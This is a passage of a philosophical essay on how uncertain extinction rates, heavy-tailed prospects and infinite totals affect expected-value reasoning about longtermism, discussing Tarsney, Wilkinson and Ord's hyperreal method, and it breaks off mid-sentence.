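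Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, reached a similar result for climate change. In his model, the harm from warming grows with the square of the temperature change, and the variance of future temperatures approaches infinity over time. He showed that if there is even an infinitesimal probability that the rate of pure time preference is close to zero, the expected discounted harm approaches infinity. The stakes in his model grow because of uncertainty about the climate, while in the extinction case they grow because the civilisation does. Both results depend on stakes that grow with time and a small chance that they are barely discounted.

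In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney applies this to a choice between two ways of spending $1 million. A philanthropic organisation can fund public health in poor countries, which he assumes would add 10,000 years of healthy life, or it can fund work to reduce existential risk, which he assumes would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by only 2 × 10^−14. He gets this figure by supposing that all human labour over those thousand years could raise the chance by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour.

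His rate r covers extinction and any other later event that wipes out the difference the money made. For example, a catastrophe could destroy the civilisation the money helped to save, or a new civilisation could arise, from space or from another species on Earth, that would have filled humanity's place if humanity had died out. In one model, humanity stays in the solar system, at roughly its present size, for up to 500 million years. In the other, it sets out for the stars in a thousand years, travels at a tenth of the speed of light, and settles 300 million people around each star it reaches. The table gives the value of reducing existential risk as a multiple of the value of the health programme.

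| r per year | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity spreads through space |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10^−4 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10^−6 | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 10^−10 | 5.9 | 4.4 × 10^19 |

In the first model, reducing existential risk does more good than the health programme only if r is below about 1 in 80 million a year. In the second, r need only be below about 1 in 7,400. Neither threshold settles the question alone, because nobody knows r or which model is right. Tarsney argues that the comparison should therefore weight each possibility by its probability, and that a small credence in the favourable cases can outweigh everything else. He gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is 10^−6 or less. The rest of his credence goes to pessimistic values. Reducing existential risk is still 47 times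 as good as the health programme in expectation, and nearly all of that comes from the one-in-a-million case of space settlement with a low r.

These totals are all finite because Tarsney ends his calculation at 10^14 years, but small values of r still dominate them, as they would an infinite sum. If we assumed his space model and spread credence evenly over rates from 0 to 1 per cent a year, rates below 10^−10 would get one part in 100 million of the credence and still contribute more than 400 billion times the value of the health programme.

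### How much credence belongs near zero

Whether the expected total is infinite depends on what it is reasonable to believe about very low extinction rates. One way to keep the total finite is to assume that the risk never falls below some minimum. A minimum of 1 in 10,000 a year gives a 99 per cent chance of surviving any particular century, but only about a 4 × 10^−44 chance of lasting a million years, which for practical purposes rules out a long-lived technological civilisation in advance. Even a civilisation that had already lasted two million years would have the same chance of lasting another million. Anyone who actually met such a civilisation would conclude that the assumed minimum was wrong.

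*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes the same objection to the Stern Review's extinction rate of 0.1 per cent a year. The implied risk over a century seems reasonable, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000, which seems much too low. The paper explains that nobody knows the rate is fixed at 0.1 per cent. If Ng's estimate, a tenth of Stern's, is equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to about 18 per cent.

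The critique adds that some suspected dangers may not exist. If superintelligent AI is impossible, for example, it was never a risk that recurred each year. As the critique puts it, quoting Talbot Page, there is "only one 'trial'", and the catastrophic hypothesis is either true or false. The critique also suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will secure humanity's long-run survival, such as a benign superintelligence strong enough to neutralise the other threats. It quotes Nick Beckstead's view that giving humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years would be overconfident.

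By Beckstead's standard, spreading credence evenly between 0 and 0.1 per cent a year is itself overconfident. It implies only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a billion years, and the expected duration is only 14,400 years because that chance is so small. If the chance were 1 per cent, the expected duration would be at least 10 million years, even with a cut-off at a billion.

Sceptics can reply that nothing supports these credences either. When a commenter asked why the chance of long-run safety should be 5 per cent rather than 0.5 or 50, the critique's author answered that it was "just my subjective judgement". Tarsney also has doubts about low rates, because most of the existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago. That is consistent with new technologies continuing to bring new risks indefinitely. If the extinction rate keeps returning to a high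 level, the expected total is finite, at least if value doesn't grow too fast.

Tarsney also declines to give a full distribution for r, because the result would depend on its tails and he thinks choosing them would take a lot of questionable guesswork. He therefore commits only to minimum credences at a few points. Even these are open to dispute. A referee suggested probabilities as low as 10^−1000 for two of his other assumptions, very fast space travel and vast populations of simulated minds. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits the evidence doesn't settle it. He also worries about a case that may rest on combinations of assumptions with a joint probability of 10^−18 or less.

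Professing ignorance of the extinction rate doesn't avoid the problem, because more than one probability distribution can represent ignorance. An even spread over rates between 0 and 0.1 per cent a year puts 90 per cent of the credence on rates above 0.01 per cent. Someone who is unsure even of the order of magnitude might instead spread credence evenly over powers of ten, but that spread can't extend all the way to zero, because there are infinitely many powers of ten to cover. It needs a floor, or lowest possible rate, and the expected duration then depends on which floor is chosen. With constant value and no cut-off in time, a floor of 10^−9 a year gives an expected duration of about 72 million years, and a floor of 10^−12 gives about 48 billion.

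The sceptics seem right that no evidence supports a particular density of credence right next to zero, and the strict infinity depends on that density. But a finite total also needs a claim about this region, either that rates below some level are impossible or that credence in them falls quickly enough towards zero, and the evidence for this is no better. Tarsney sees no clear reason to rule out values of r as low as 10^−20 a year. Mixing the two positions doesn't make the expectation finite. With 99 per cent credence in a known risk of 0.1 per cent a year and 1 per cent in the even spread, the expected duration is still infinite, although with constant value and a cut-off at a billion years it is only about 1,130 years.

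Waiting for more evidence won't help much. If the annual risk is one in a million, humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 10,000 years, and if it is one in ten billion, the chance is 99.9999 per cent. Surviving that long would therefore hardly favour one estimate over the other. Yet in Tarsney's model of a civilisation spreading through space, the value of the same $1 million differs between the two estimates by a factor of nearly a trillion.

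## When the expected value of the future is undefined

If the probability of survival falls slowly enough and every year of survival adds something good, the expected value of the future is infinite. If long futures might also be bad, the same slow decline can leave the expected value undefined, even if life is certain to die out and every possible future has a finite value.

An expected value is G − B, where G is the sum of probability times value over all outcomes better than zero, and B is the sum of probability times badness over all outcomes worse than zero. If both are finite, the expected value is an ordinary number. If only G is infinite, it is ∞, and if only B is infinite, it is −∞. If both are infinite, it is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, start from a stricter definition that requires G + B to be finite, but they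 add that one can extend it to cases where only one of the two is infinite.

### The Pasadena and Agnesi games

The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in *Vexing expectations* (2004). Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the stake is 2^n/n, which the player wins if n is odd and pays if n is even. The possible results are therefore +2, −2, +8/3, −4 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

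1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

In this order, the sum approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. But suppose one takes two negative terms after each positive one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − …

Every term of the original sum still appears exactly once. If we subtract the first negative term in each group of three from the positive term before it, we get 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original sum, or about 0.35.

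Reordering the terms can produce any total, because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. To reach 100, one adds positive terms until the sum passes 100, then negative terms until it drops below 100, and repeats. Since the terms shrink toward zero, the sum settles on 100.

Nover and Hájek argue that the game's value shouldn't depend on the order in which its outcomes are listed, even though the coin tosses come in a natural order. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, they imagine a set of cards, each showing the payoff for one possible outcome. Someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game hasn't changed, so its value shouldn't change either. They also describe the Altadena game, which pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game for every outcome. Altadena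 is obviously the better game, but expected value theory can't rank it higher because neither game has an expected value.

In the Agnesi game, the value v can be any number, positive or negative, with probability density

p(v) = 1/(π(1 + v²))

This curve is known as the Witch of Agnesi, and *Decision theory meets the Witch of Agnesi* (Alexander, 2012) discusses what it means for decision theory. The curve is symmetric about zero and has very heavy tails. The chance of a value above 100 is about 1 in 314, and the chance of one above 1,000 is about 1 in 3,142. Because raising the threshold tenfold makes exceeding it only about ten times less likely, each tenfold range of large values adds about 0.73 to G. There are infinitely many such ranges, so G is infinite, and by symmetry so is B.

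The value calculated for the game depends on how one cuts off the two tails before moving the cut-offs outwards. If both cut-offs are always the same distance from zero, the two sides cancel and the value is zero. If the upper cut-off is always twice as far from zero as the lower one, the value approaches 0.22, and if its distance is the square of the lower one's, the value grows without limit. Averaging over repeated plays doesn't produce a definite value either, because the average result of a million independent plays has exactly the same distribution as a single play.

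### Settlements that multiply and die out

Hájek called one version of the Pasadena game "a highly idealised thought experiment about a physically impossible game". Wilkinson quotes this remark and then argues that humanity's actual future may, like the game, have an undefined expected value.

He starts from a date t, perhaps a thousand or a billion years from now, after which present evidence supports no specific predictions except that physical trends will continue. He thinks it would be wildly overconfident to give life no chance of surviving until then. He supposes that after t, life may consist of many settlements so far apart that nothing happening in one, including a disaster, can affect another. This is physically possible under the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's accelerating expansion will eventually carry distant groups of galaxies apart too fast for light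 to pass between them.

In each period, every settlement has the same chance of founding a new one and the same chance of dying out, independently of the others. Wilkinson assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying out. Each year's value is proportional to the number of settlements, so the total value is proportional to the number of settlement-years. He calls this assumption conservative because it ignores growth within settlements. Nobody knows whether an average settlement-year will be good or bad, so he begins by giving each possibility a probability of one half.

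The heavy tails come from the way settlements multiply. Suppose there is one settlement at first, and each settlement is always as likely to found another as to die out. The number of settlements then changes like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. The gambler is certain to go broke eventually, just as life in the model is certain to die out, but this can take a very long time. The chance that more than 100 settlements ever exist in total is about 5.6 per cent. The chance is about 0.56 per cent for more than 10,000 and 0.056 per cent for more than a million.

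A future with 100 times as many settlements is thus only ten times less likely, so each hundredfold increase contributes about ten times as much to the expected total as the one before. This makes the tails heavier than those of the Agnesi game. For simplicity, Wilkinson replaces the exact distribution with one whose tails behave in the same way, which he calls the Aquila game:

p(v) = a/(b + |v|√|v|)

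where a and b are positive constants. Every outcome is finite, but G and B are both infinite.

The match depends on equal rates, as the exact formula in Wilkinson's footnote shows. Let λ be the rate at which a settlement founds new ones and μ the rate at which it dies out. If λ is below μ, the expected number of settlement-years is a finite 1/(μ − λ). If λ is above μ, life has a chance of 1 − μ/λ of never dying out, so the total can be infinite, a possibility Wilkinson wanted to exclude. His conclusion doesn't really need exactly equal rates, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If credence is spread evenly over values of λ from zero up to μ, life is certain to die out, yet the average of 1/(μ − λ) is infinite, just as the average of 1/r is when credence in the extinction rate r reaches down to zero.

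### Why a small credence is enough

Wilkinson admits that even odds of a good or bad future are unrealistic. He expects that future people will more likely try to make their descendants happy than miserable, and that they will have the technology to succeed. He therefore introduces the Skewed Aquila game, which replaces a with a₁ for positive values and a₂ for negative ones. The expected value is still undefined, because even if a₂ is a thousandth of a₁, the negative side is still infinite.

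The same reasoning applies to the model as a whole. Suppose someone gives it a probability of one in a billion and is otherwise sure of a future with a finite expected value. G and B for the whole prospect are still infinite, because a billionth of infinity is infinite, so the prospect has no expected value either. Adding the value of events before t leaves the expected value undefined, unless those events and the ones after t offset each other in a very particular way that nobody has reason to expect.

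The undefined result depends on the uncertainty being about an average that all the settlements share. If each settlement instead had an independent 60 per cent chance of being good and a 40 per cent chance of being equally bad, a future with a million settlements would almost certainly be good overall. Bad totals would become so rare as the number of settlements grew that B would be finite, and the expected value would be positive infinity. The expected value is therefore undefined only if there is some chance that settlements are bad for a common reason. That seems plausible, since they could all inherit values or institutions from the civilisation that founded them.

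### The five test cases

Wilkinson describes five choices that any adequate theory should handle. To keep them simple, he counts only the value from an Aquila game, skewed or not, and the direct benefits of the choice.

| Case | The choice | The verdict Wilkinson expects |
|---|---|---|
| No Change | Which of two breakfast cereals to eat, with no evidence that it affects the future | The options are equally good |
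| Improving the Present | Whether to save a child's life, with the far-future prospect unchanged | Saving the child is better |
| Improving the Future | Whether to campaign for political institutions that would make a long future more likely to be good | Campaigning is better |
| Reducing Extinction Risk | Whether to raise the chance of surviving until t | It depends on the skew |
| Multifarious Changes | Whether to do something with several of these effects at once | Often unclear, but the options should be comparable |

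Expected value theory alone doesn't rank any of these pairs. It doesn't even imply that the two identical prospects in No Change are equally good. In Improving the Present, saving the child adds the same benefit to every possible outcome, but the theory doesn't imply that saving the child is better. In Improving the Future, the campaign raises the chance of reaching any given level of value, but the theory doesn't imply that running it is better either.

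Adding two rules could resolve these three cases. Under the first, options with identical probabilities are equally good. Under the second, a form of stochastic dominance, an option is better if, for every level of value, it gives a higher chance of doing at least that well. Wilkinson finds both rules very plausible.

Dominance doesn't settle the case of extinction risk, although Wilkinson says in a footnote that it does. Suppose an intervention raises the chance of surviving until t from 50 to 51 per cent, and extinction has a value of zero. The intervention makes both extremely good and extremely bad futures more likely, so neither option is at least as likely as the other to reach every level of value.

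Wilkinson's main argument for ranking these options relies instead on cancelling good outcomes against equally bad ones. In the unskewed game, each good outcome is exactly as likely as an equally bad one, so he thinks survival should count as zero, the same as extinction, and the intervention makes no difference. If the game is skewed towards good futures, survival is better than zero and the intervention is worth having. If it is skewed towards bad futures, doing nothing is better. This is sensible, but it adds a rule to expected value theory, which gives no reason to treat ∞ − ∞ as zero.

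The problem remains even if doing nothing means certain extinction and the intervention guarantees survival. Doing nothing would then have an expected value of zero, but the intervention's expected value would be undefined, so the two couldn't be compared, however strongly the odds favoured a good future.

Wilkinson considers Multifarious Changes the most realistic case. In it, a programme against deadly pandemics lowers the risk of extinction, spares future people some lesser pandemics if humanity survives, and uses money that could have helped poor people today. The programme's supporters and critics disagree about how these effects compare, and expected value theory can't settle the disagreement even if everyone agrees on all the probabilities.

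In the 2022 working-paper version, Wilkinson presents this as a threat to longtermism, because longtermism's usual premises then fail to show that any option is better than any other. He responds by extending expected value theory so that it ranks all five pairs, and he shows that a suitable kind of sensitivity to risk would also rank them.

### Limits on growth and shared catastrophes

The number of settlements may have a physical limit. If there is room for only K settlements at a time, and founding and dying out are otherwise equally likely, the expected total is exactly K times the average lifetime of one settlement, which could be enormous but is finite. The standard cosmological model gives some reason to expect such a limit, because the accelerating expansion that isolates settlements also puts most of the universe beyond the reach of each one.

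Wilkinson replies that endless exponential growth may well be impossible, but nobody knows that it is, so the possibility deserves some credence. He also replies that the Aquila game doesn't require endless growth, since it assigns zero probability to an infinite number of settlement-years. This second reply doesn't address a fixed limit on the number of settlements. In his model, life always dies out, but it must be able to grow to any size before then, and a fixed limit prevents that.

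His case therefore depends on some chance that no limit exists. He suggests that future people might create new "baby universes" and settle them, and he cites work by physicists on whether quantum tunnelling or black holes could make this possible. He describes the science as far from settled. That uncertainty makes it hard to justify being certain that a limit exists, but it also means that the undefined expectation depends on much more speculative physics than the isolation of galaxies does.

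Catastrophes that strike every settlement at once raise a similar problem. Suppose some exotic physical event has a constant chance h per year of ending life everywhere. If settlements otherwise establish new ones as fast as they die out, the expected total is 1/h settlement-years, which is finite, as in the Simple Model.

Wilkinson replies that such events may be physically impossible. If they are, isolation does protect life, and a small credence in that possibility is enough to make the expected value undefined again. This reply seems right, but it depends on how much credence to give to a risk near zero, as do the infinite totals that come from an unknown extinction rate.

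### Whether any credence is required

A sceptic might instead refuse to give the model any credence. Wilkinson takes this kind of refusal seriously when he discusses a simpler argument, which starts from the possibility that a stranger will one day offer somebody a Pasadena game with moral stakes. The argument says that since this isn't logically impossible, its probability is above zero, and that this would be enough to make the expected value of the whole future undefined.

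Wilkinson isn't convinced, for two reasons. First, people may know that nobody will ever play the game, perhaps because it would break some physical law, and on some theories of rationality, one should give no probability to what one knows to be false. Second, even if one should give every possible outcome some probability, it doesn't follow that one should give some to every possible probability distribution. Wilkinson thinks the settlement model makes a stronger case, because ruling out survival until t would be far more overconfident than ruling out a Pasadena game.

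The distinction between outcomes and distributions also matters for the settlement model. Suppose someone thinks that the chance of the future's total value exceeding v, in either direction, falls in proportion to 1/v² for large v. This person doesn't rule out any finite total, however good or bad, yet the expected value is finite. Being open-minded about survival, or about how large the future could be, therefore doesn't commit anyone to an undefined expectation. An undefined expectation requires some credence in a process where the probability of very large totals falls only slowly as the totals grow, such as settlements multiplying without limit.

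Anyone who thinks that process is possible will find it hard to give it a probability of exactly zero, so Wilkinson's argument survives the objection. But the objection does show how heavily his argument relies on a very small credence. Someone could think the model almost certainly false and still be unable to compare even trivial options, such as two breakfast cereals, because of it.

One response is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested disregarding any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less, because a healthy man of 56 disregards his chance of dying within a day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard objection that every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability far below this threshold, yet one of them is certain to come up. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a more careful version, in which the threshold varies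 from one decision to another and people are allowed, but not required, to ignore chances below it.

The answer to Wilkinson's problem also depends on what one ignores. Setting aside the whole settlement model would leave an ordinary expected value, if the rest of the future has one. Setting aside only the model's most extreme outcomes can give almost any answer, depending on which ones are dropped. Sprenger and Heesen make this point about repeated Pasadena games. The game becomes infinitely good if one ignores a small enough set of terrible outcomes, and infinitely bad if one ignores a similar set of wonderful ones. The two sets are equally improbable, so their probabilities give no reason to ignore one rather than the other.

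### If bad futures were excluded

Now suppose that no future could be worse than extinction. Then B is zero, G is still infinite, and the expected value is infinite instead of undefined. This allows some comparisons. Two identical prospects are now equal, and any chance of surviving until t is better than certain extinction.

The theory still gives the wrong answer in most of the test cases, because the total is ∞ whether or not one saves a child, makes good futures even better or raises the chance of survival. It now implies that the options in these cases are equally good, whereas before it implied that they were incomparable.

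This requires only that B be finite, not that every bad future be excluded. B could be finite if miserable civilisations always stayed small or died out quickly. But a civilisation can be good at settling new places without treating its inhabitants well, so cruelty and misrule may not limit its expansion. The AI takeovers that Greaves and MacAskill describe could also fill other star systems with digital minds whose lives might go badly. B remains infinite as long as there is some chance that bad futures grow as freely as good ones.

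## Comparing options whose totals diverge

One option can be better than another even if both have infinite totals. For example, a future in which everyone has a welfare of 2 in every century, forever, is plainly better than one in which everyone has a welfare of 1. Most methods for ranking such pairs compare the options piece by piece before adding anything up, so that whatever the options share cancels.

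### Running totals

Economists who study endless streams of welfare often use the overtaking criterion, under which option A is better than option B if A's running total is always higher after some date. Suppose A yields 0, 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on in successive centuries, while B yields 1 in every century. A's running total is 0, 3, 4, 5 and B's is 1, 2, 3, 4 over the first four centuries, so A is ahead by one from the second century onwards.

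The criterion also works with expected values. If each century is worth 1 while humanity exists, a 50 per cent chance of an endless future has a running total of 0.50t after t centuries, and a 51 per cent chance has 0.51t. The safer option is always ahead, even though both totals grow without limit. It is also ahead if the hazard rate falls as 1/t after the danger has passed, but its lead then grows by only about 23 years' worth of value for each tenfold increase in the horizon.

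If the options keep overtaking each other, the criterion gives no ranking. The streams 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 have running totals of 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, so each is ahead every other century forever. The criterion also needs a natural order for adding up value. Time provides one, but people scattered through an infinite universe have no natural order.

### Differences at each place

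Tarsney and Wilkinson defend a principle called Sum of Differences, which needs no order. For each place where value can occur, such as a person or a point in space and time, we subtract its value in one outcome from its value in the other. Someone who doesn't exist in an outcome counts as 0 there. In their example, two outcomes differ for only three of infinitely many people.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Everyone else |
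|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A minus B | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1, so A is better. Sum of Differences applies only if the sum is the same in every order, or grows to infinity in every order. This makes it hard to dispute, but it ranks fewer pairs than overtaking does. Suppose A is worth 2 in odd centuries and 0 in even ones, and B is worth 0 in odd centuries and 1 in even ones. A's running total is always ahead, so overtaking ranks A higher. But the differences are +2, −1, +2, −1, ..., and adding three losses for every gain takes the sum to minus infinity, so Sum of Differences doesn't rank the pair.

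To compare uncertain options, Tarsney and Wilkinson use a principle called Sum of Value-Probability Differences. For each place, one multiplies each value it might have by the difference in that value's probability between the two options, then adds up the results. The next table applies this to two options that differ only in the chance of an endless future.

| | Life 1 | Life 2 | Life 3 | Life 4 | … |
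|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existing under option A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | … |
| Chance of existing under option B | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% | … |
| B's advantage if every life is worth 1 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | … |
| B's advantage if lives alternate between 1 and −1 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 | … |

If every life is worth 1, the advantages add up to infinity in any order, so B, the safer option, is better. If good and bad lives alternate, the sum depends on the order, and the principle gives no ranking. Tarsney and Wilkinson don't think intuition settles this case either. The future in question would contain infinitely many good and infinitely many bad lives, and it isn't obvious that anyone should want to make it more likely.

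Places with the same prospects under both options contribute nothing to the comparison. This avoids infinitarian paralysis whenever present choices predictably affect only a finite part of an infinite universe. Boltzmann brains are minds that random fluctuations might produce long after the universe has run down. They are a harder case because some versions of the standard cosmological model imply that infinitely many will appear, and present actions may influence which ones do. But nobody can tell how, so the probability of any particular one appearing is the same whatever people choose, and none of them affects the comparison.

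The principle does not settle one case that looks easy. Suppose an endless future has a fixed 10 per cent chance of coming about, and its lives will all be worth 2 or all be worth 1. An option raises the chance that they are all worth 2 from 5 to 5.1 per cent and lowers the chance that they are all worth 1 from 5 to 4.9 per cent. Each life then contributes +0.002 and −0.001, and infinitely many such gains and losses have no definite sum. Tarsney and Wilkinson address this by measuring the value of every life from a baseline of 1. The contributions become +0.001 and 0, so the sum is infinite and the option is better.

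No baseline helps if an option is better for infinitely many people and worse for infinitely many others. In another of their examples, the future holds lives worth 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on under one set of institutions, and 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on under another. Making the first set one percentage point more likely lowers the expected value of every odd-numbered person's life by 0.01 and raises that of every even-numbered person's life by 0.02. This is an improvement under the overtaking criterion if the people live in that order. Without an order, the sum of these changes is undefined.

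Such conflicts could be common, because large choices usually affect which people will exist. If the places are people, Sum of Differences can't rank two endless futures with nobody in common, even if everyone in one is twice as well off as everyone in the other. Tarsney and Wilkinson think infinite effects strengthen the case for longtermism wherever one can compare them, since they outweigh any finite effect and lie almost entirely in the far future. They see widespread incomparability as the greater threat to longtermism.

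### Infinite numbers of different sizes

A ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another. Ord proposes to measure this by giving each divergent total its own infinite number. He lists the running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and treats the endless list as a single number, ω. Arithmetic on these numbers works entry by entry, so 2 + 2 + 2 + …, with running totals 2, 4, 6, …, equals 2ω, and 0 + 1 + 1 + …, with running totals 0, 1, 2, …, equals ω − 1.

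The next step is to decide when two lists represent the same number. They do if they differ in only finitely many positions. Other pairs are harder to settle, such as two lists that agree at every odd position and disagree at every even one. To settle these, one must call either the odd positions or the even ones "large", and do the same for every other way of splitting the positions in two. The choices must be consistent, so any set containing a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. Mathematicians call a complete set of such choices a free ultrafilter. Two lists are then equal if they agree on a large set, and one is greater if its entries are greater on a large set.

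The hyperreals include the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitely small ones, and they obey the same basic algebra as the reals. Ord's innovation is to treat a sum or integral "to infinity" as one that stops at the infinite hyperreal ω.

If each century is worth 1, a 50 per cent chance of an endless future is now worth 0.50ω and a 51 per cent chance is worth 0.51ω. The gain is 0.01ω, so the one-line calculation works again. If the riskier option also saves five centuries' worth of value in the present, it is worth 0.50ω + 5, which is more than 0.50ω but still less than 0.51ω.

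The same method measures the infinite expected durations that come from an uncertain extinction rate, by replacing the cut-off date with ω. If credence about the rate is spread evenly between 0 and K, the expected duration grows with the logarithm of the cut-off, so it becomes a number of order log(ω). If credence follows a gamma distribution with shape ½, the expected duration grows with the square root of the cut-off and becomes a number of order √ω.

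| Credence about the future | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| Known constant extinction rate r | 1/r, which is finite |
| Constant rate, evenly spread between 0 and K | order of log(ω) |
| Constant rate, gamma distribution with shape ½ | order of √ω |
| Chance p of never going extinct | at least pω |

Ord calls log(ω) and √ω lesser infinities. They are infinite, but smaller than every ordinary fraction of ω. A one-in-a-billion chance of a truly endless future therefore outranks the whole expectation produced by the even spread, and any other real chance above zero would do the same. (Ord accepts that this makes his method fanatical.)

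How relevant the hyperreal ranking is depends on how far ahead one can realistically look. If K is 0.1 per cent a year and the cut-off is a billion years, the one-in-a-billion chance contributes one expected year and the even spread contributes 14,400. The two become equal only at a cut-off between 24 and 25 trillion years, and the hyperreal ranking holds only beyond that point.

Ord's method also changes the assessment of a scheme by the physicist Freeman Dyson, which people usually take to be as valuable as uninterrupted life. Dyson suggested in 1979 that a finite store of energy could support infinitely many years of experience if life alternated fixed periods of activity with ever longer hibernation. If the length of each hibernation is a fixed multiple of the last, the scheme has a value of the order of log(ω), because the active years up to any date grow only with the logarithm of that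 date.

### What the infinite numbers cost

Some answers depend on the ultrafilter. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. It equals ω/2 + 1/2 if the set of odd positions is large under the ultrafilter, and −ω/2 if the set of even positions is. Nobody can write down a complete ultrafilter, so Ord accepts only the claims that hold under all of them and calls the rest indeterminate. Whether this sum is positive is indeterminate, but adding 7 to one of its terms raises it by exactly 7 under every ultrafilter, so we can know that saving a child makes the future better without knowing whether the future is good.

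If we accept only rankings that hold under every ultrafilter, the hyperreal method ranks streams exactly as the overtaking criterion does. Ord concedes that overtaking is simpler for anyone who only wants a ranking. The hyperreals also give the totals sizes, so we can say how much better an option is or use the result in further calculations.

Ord also has no principled reason for stopping at ω. Stopping at ω/2 would cover every finite date just as well, and there is no smallest infinite hyperreal to choose instead. He suggests that ω might be an arbitrary unit, like the platinum rod that once defined the metre.

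Shifting a stream in time changes its value. If an improving future, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on, starts one period late, it becomes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its total falls by ω. The delayed stream is the same as the original with 1 subtracted from every period, which is surely worse, so the lower total need not reflect a bias against later welfare, even though it looks like one. The loss is also infinitely smaller than the loss from a one-percentage-point drop in the probability of survival. The original stream is worth about ω²/2, so that drop reduces expected value by about 0.005ω².

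Expected values also depend on how one groups the possibilities. One example is the prospect with a 1/2 chance of lasting two centuries, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight and so on. Each possible outcome contributes one century to the expected value, so adding up the outcomes gives ω. Adding up the survival curve century by century gives only about log₂(ω). Ord describes the same conflict for gambles with this pattern of payoffs, and he thinks adding up the results from worst to best by probability may resolve it.

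### Comparing undefined prospects

An undefined expected value results from an option's probabilities as well as its values. Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, argues that the proposed extensions of expected utility theory often give no ranking even when the right one seems obvious. Two of them fail on the Aquila game, which he uses to represent a future in which settlements multiply.

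Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory, which Colyvan, Hájek and Christopher Meacham later strengthened, orders each option's possible results from worst to best. It then compares results at the same position, such as the two medians, and averages the differences. If one option adds a fixed benefit to every outcome, every difference is positive, so that option is better. But compared with a 50 per cent chance of playing the Aquila game, a 51 per cent chance has better results at the top of the range and worse ones at the bottom. The positive and negative differences both have an infinite average, so the theory can't rank the options in a choice about extinction risk.

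Kenny Easwaran's weak expectation (2008) is the value that a game's average result approaches over many independent plays. The Pasadena game has one, but Alexander (2011) objects in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* that it may be a very poor guide to the value of a single play. The Aquila game has no weak expectation because its tails are so heavy that the average of 100 plays is spread roughly 100 times as widely as the result of one. Weak expectations therefore can't rank any of Wilkinson's five test cases.

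Wilkinson defends what he calls invariant value theory. It also lines up an option's results from worst to best, then removes an equally improbable slice from each end, adds up the rest, and lets the slices shrink. In symbols, if v(P) is the result a fraction P of the way along, the invariant value is

IV = lim (ε → 0) ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of v(P) dP

The Aquila game is symmetric, so its two sides cancel for every ε and its value is 0. Adding a fixed benefit s to every outcome changes the value to s. To compare games with unequal tails, Wilkinson applies the same trimming to the differences between two options, which gives the verdicts he wanted in all five cases. If the game is weighted towards good futures, the advantage of a higher chance of survival grows without limit as ε shrinks, so even a tiny increase in that chance is worth more than any finite benefit to people today.

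Two later proposals, Easwaran's from 2014 and Meacham's extension of it, also pass his tests. Easwaran's 2014 method cuts off results more than a certain distance from zero, rather than equal probabilities from each end. The difference matters if prospects have different tails. Suppose the chance of a total above v is a/√v for large v, and the chance of one below −v is b/√v. Cutting off equal probabilities then leaves an expected value proportional to a² − b², while cutting off at equal values leaves one proportional to a − b.

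| Prospect | a | b | a² − b² | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Even chance of X or Z | 1.5 | 3 | −6.75 | −1.5 |
| Even chance of Y or Z | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

Z is a prospect with a = 0 and b = 4. Wilkinson's method ranks X above Y, but it ranks an even chance of X or Z below an even chance of Y or Z. This violates Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change their ranking. Wilkinson admits the violation and replies that no theory can keep Independence here without giving up some other plausible principle.

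Cutting off equal values puts Y ahead of X. Wilkinson defends trimming both ends at the same speed on the grounds that a prospect spread symmetrically around some value should have exactly that value. This argument rules out lopsided trimming, but it doesn't show which of the two methods is right, because cutting off equal values also meets this requirement for the Aquila game. The two methods agree about options that differ only in the probability of survival. Changing only that probability multiplies a and b by the same factor, and a² − b² is positive exactly when a − b is. The methods can disagree about options that also change what kind of future humanity gets.

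### Options that share the same later risks

For some choices, none of this machinery is necessary. Ord, in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), considers a risky technology that humanity survives with probability s and that multiplies everyone's welfare by k ever after. He was generalising a result of the economist Charles Jones about the gains and dangers of advanced AI. Let S(t) be the survival curve after the initial danger, n(t) the population, u(t) the welfare of a typical person and d(t) any discount factor. Up to a horizon T, the future without the technology is worth

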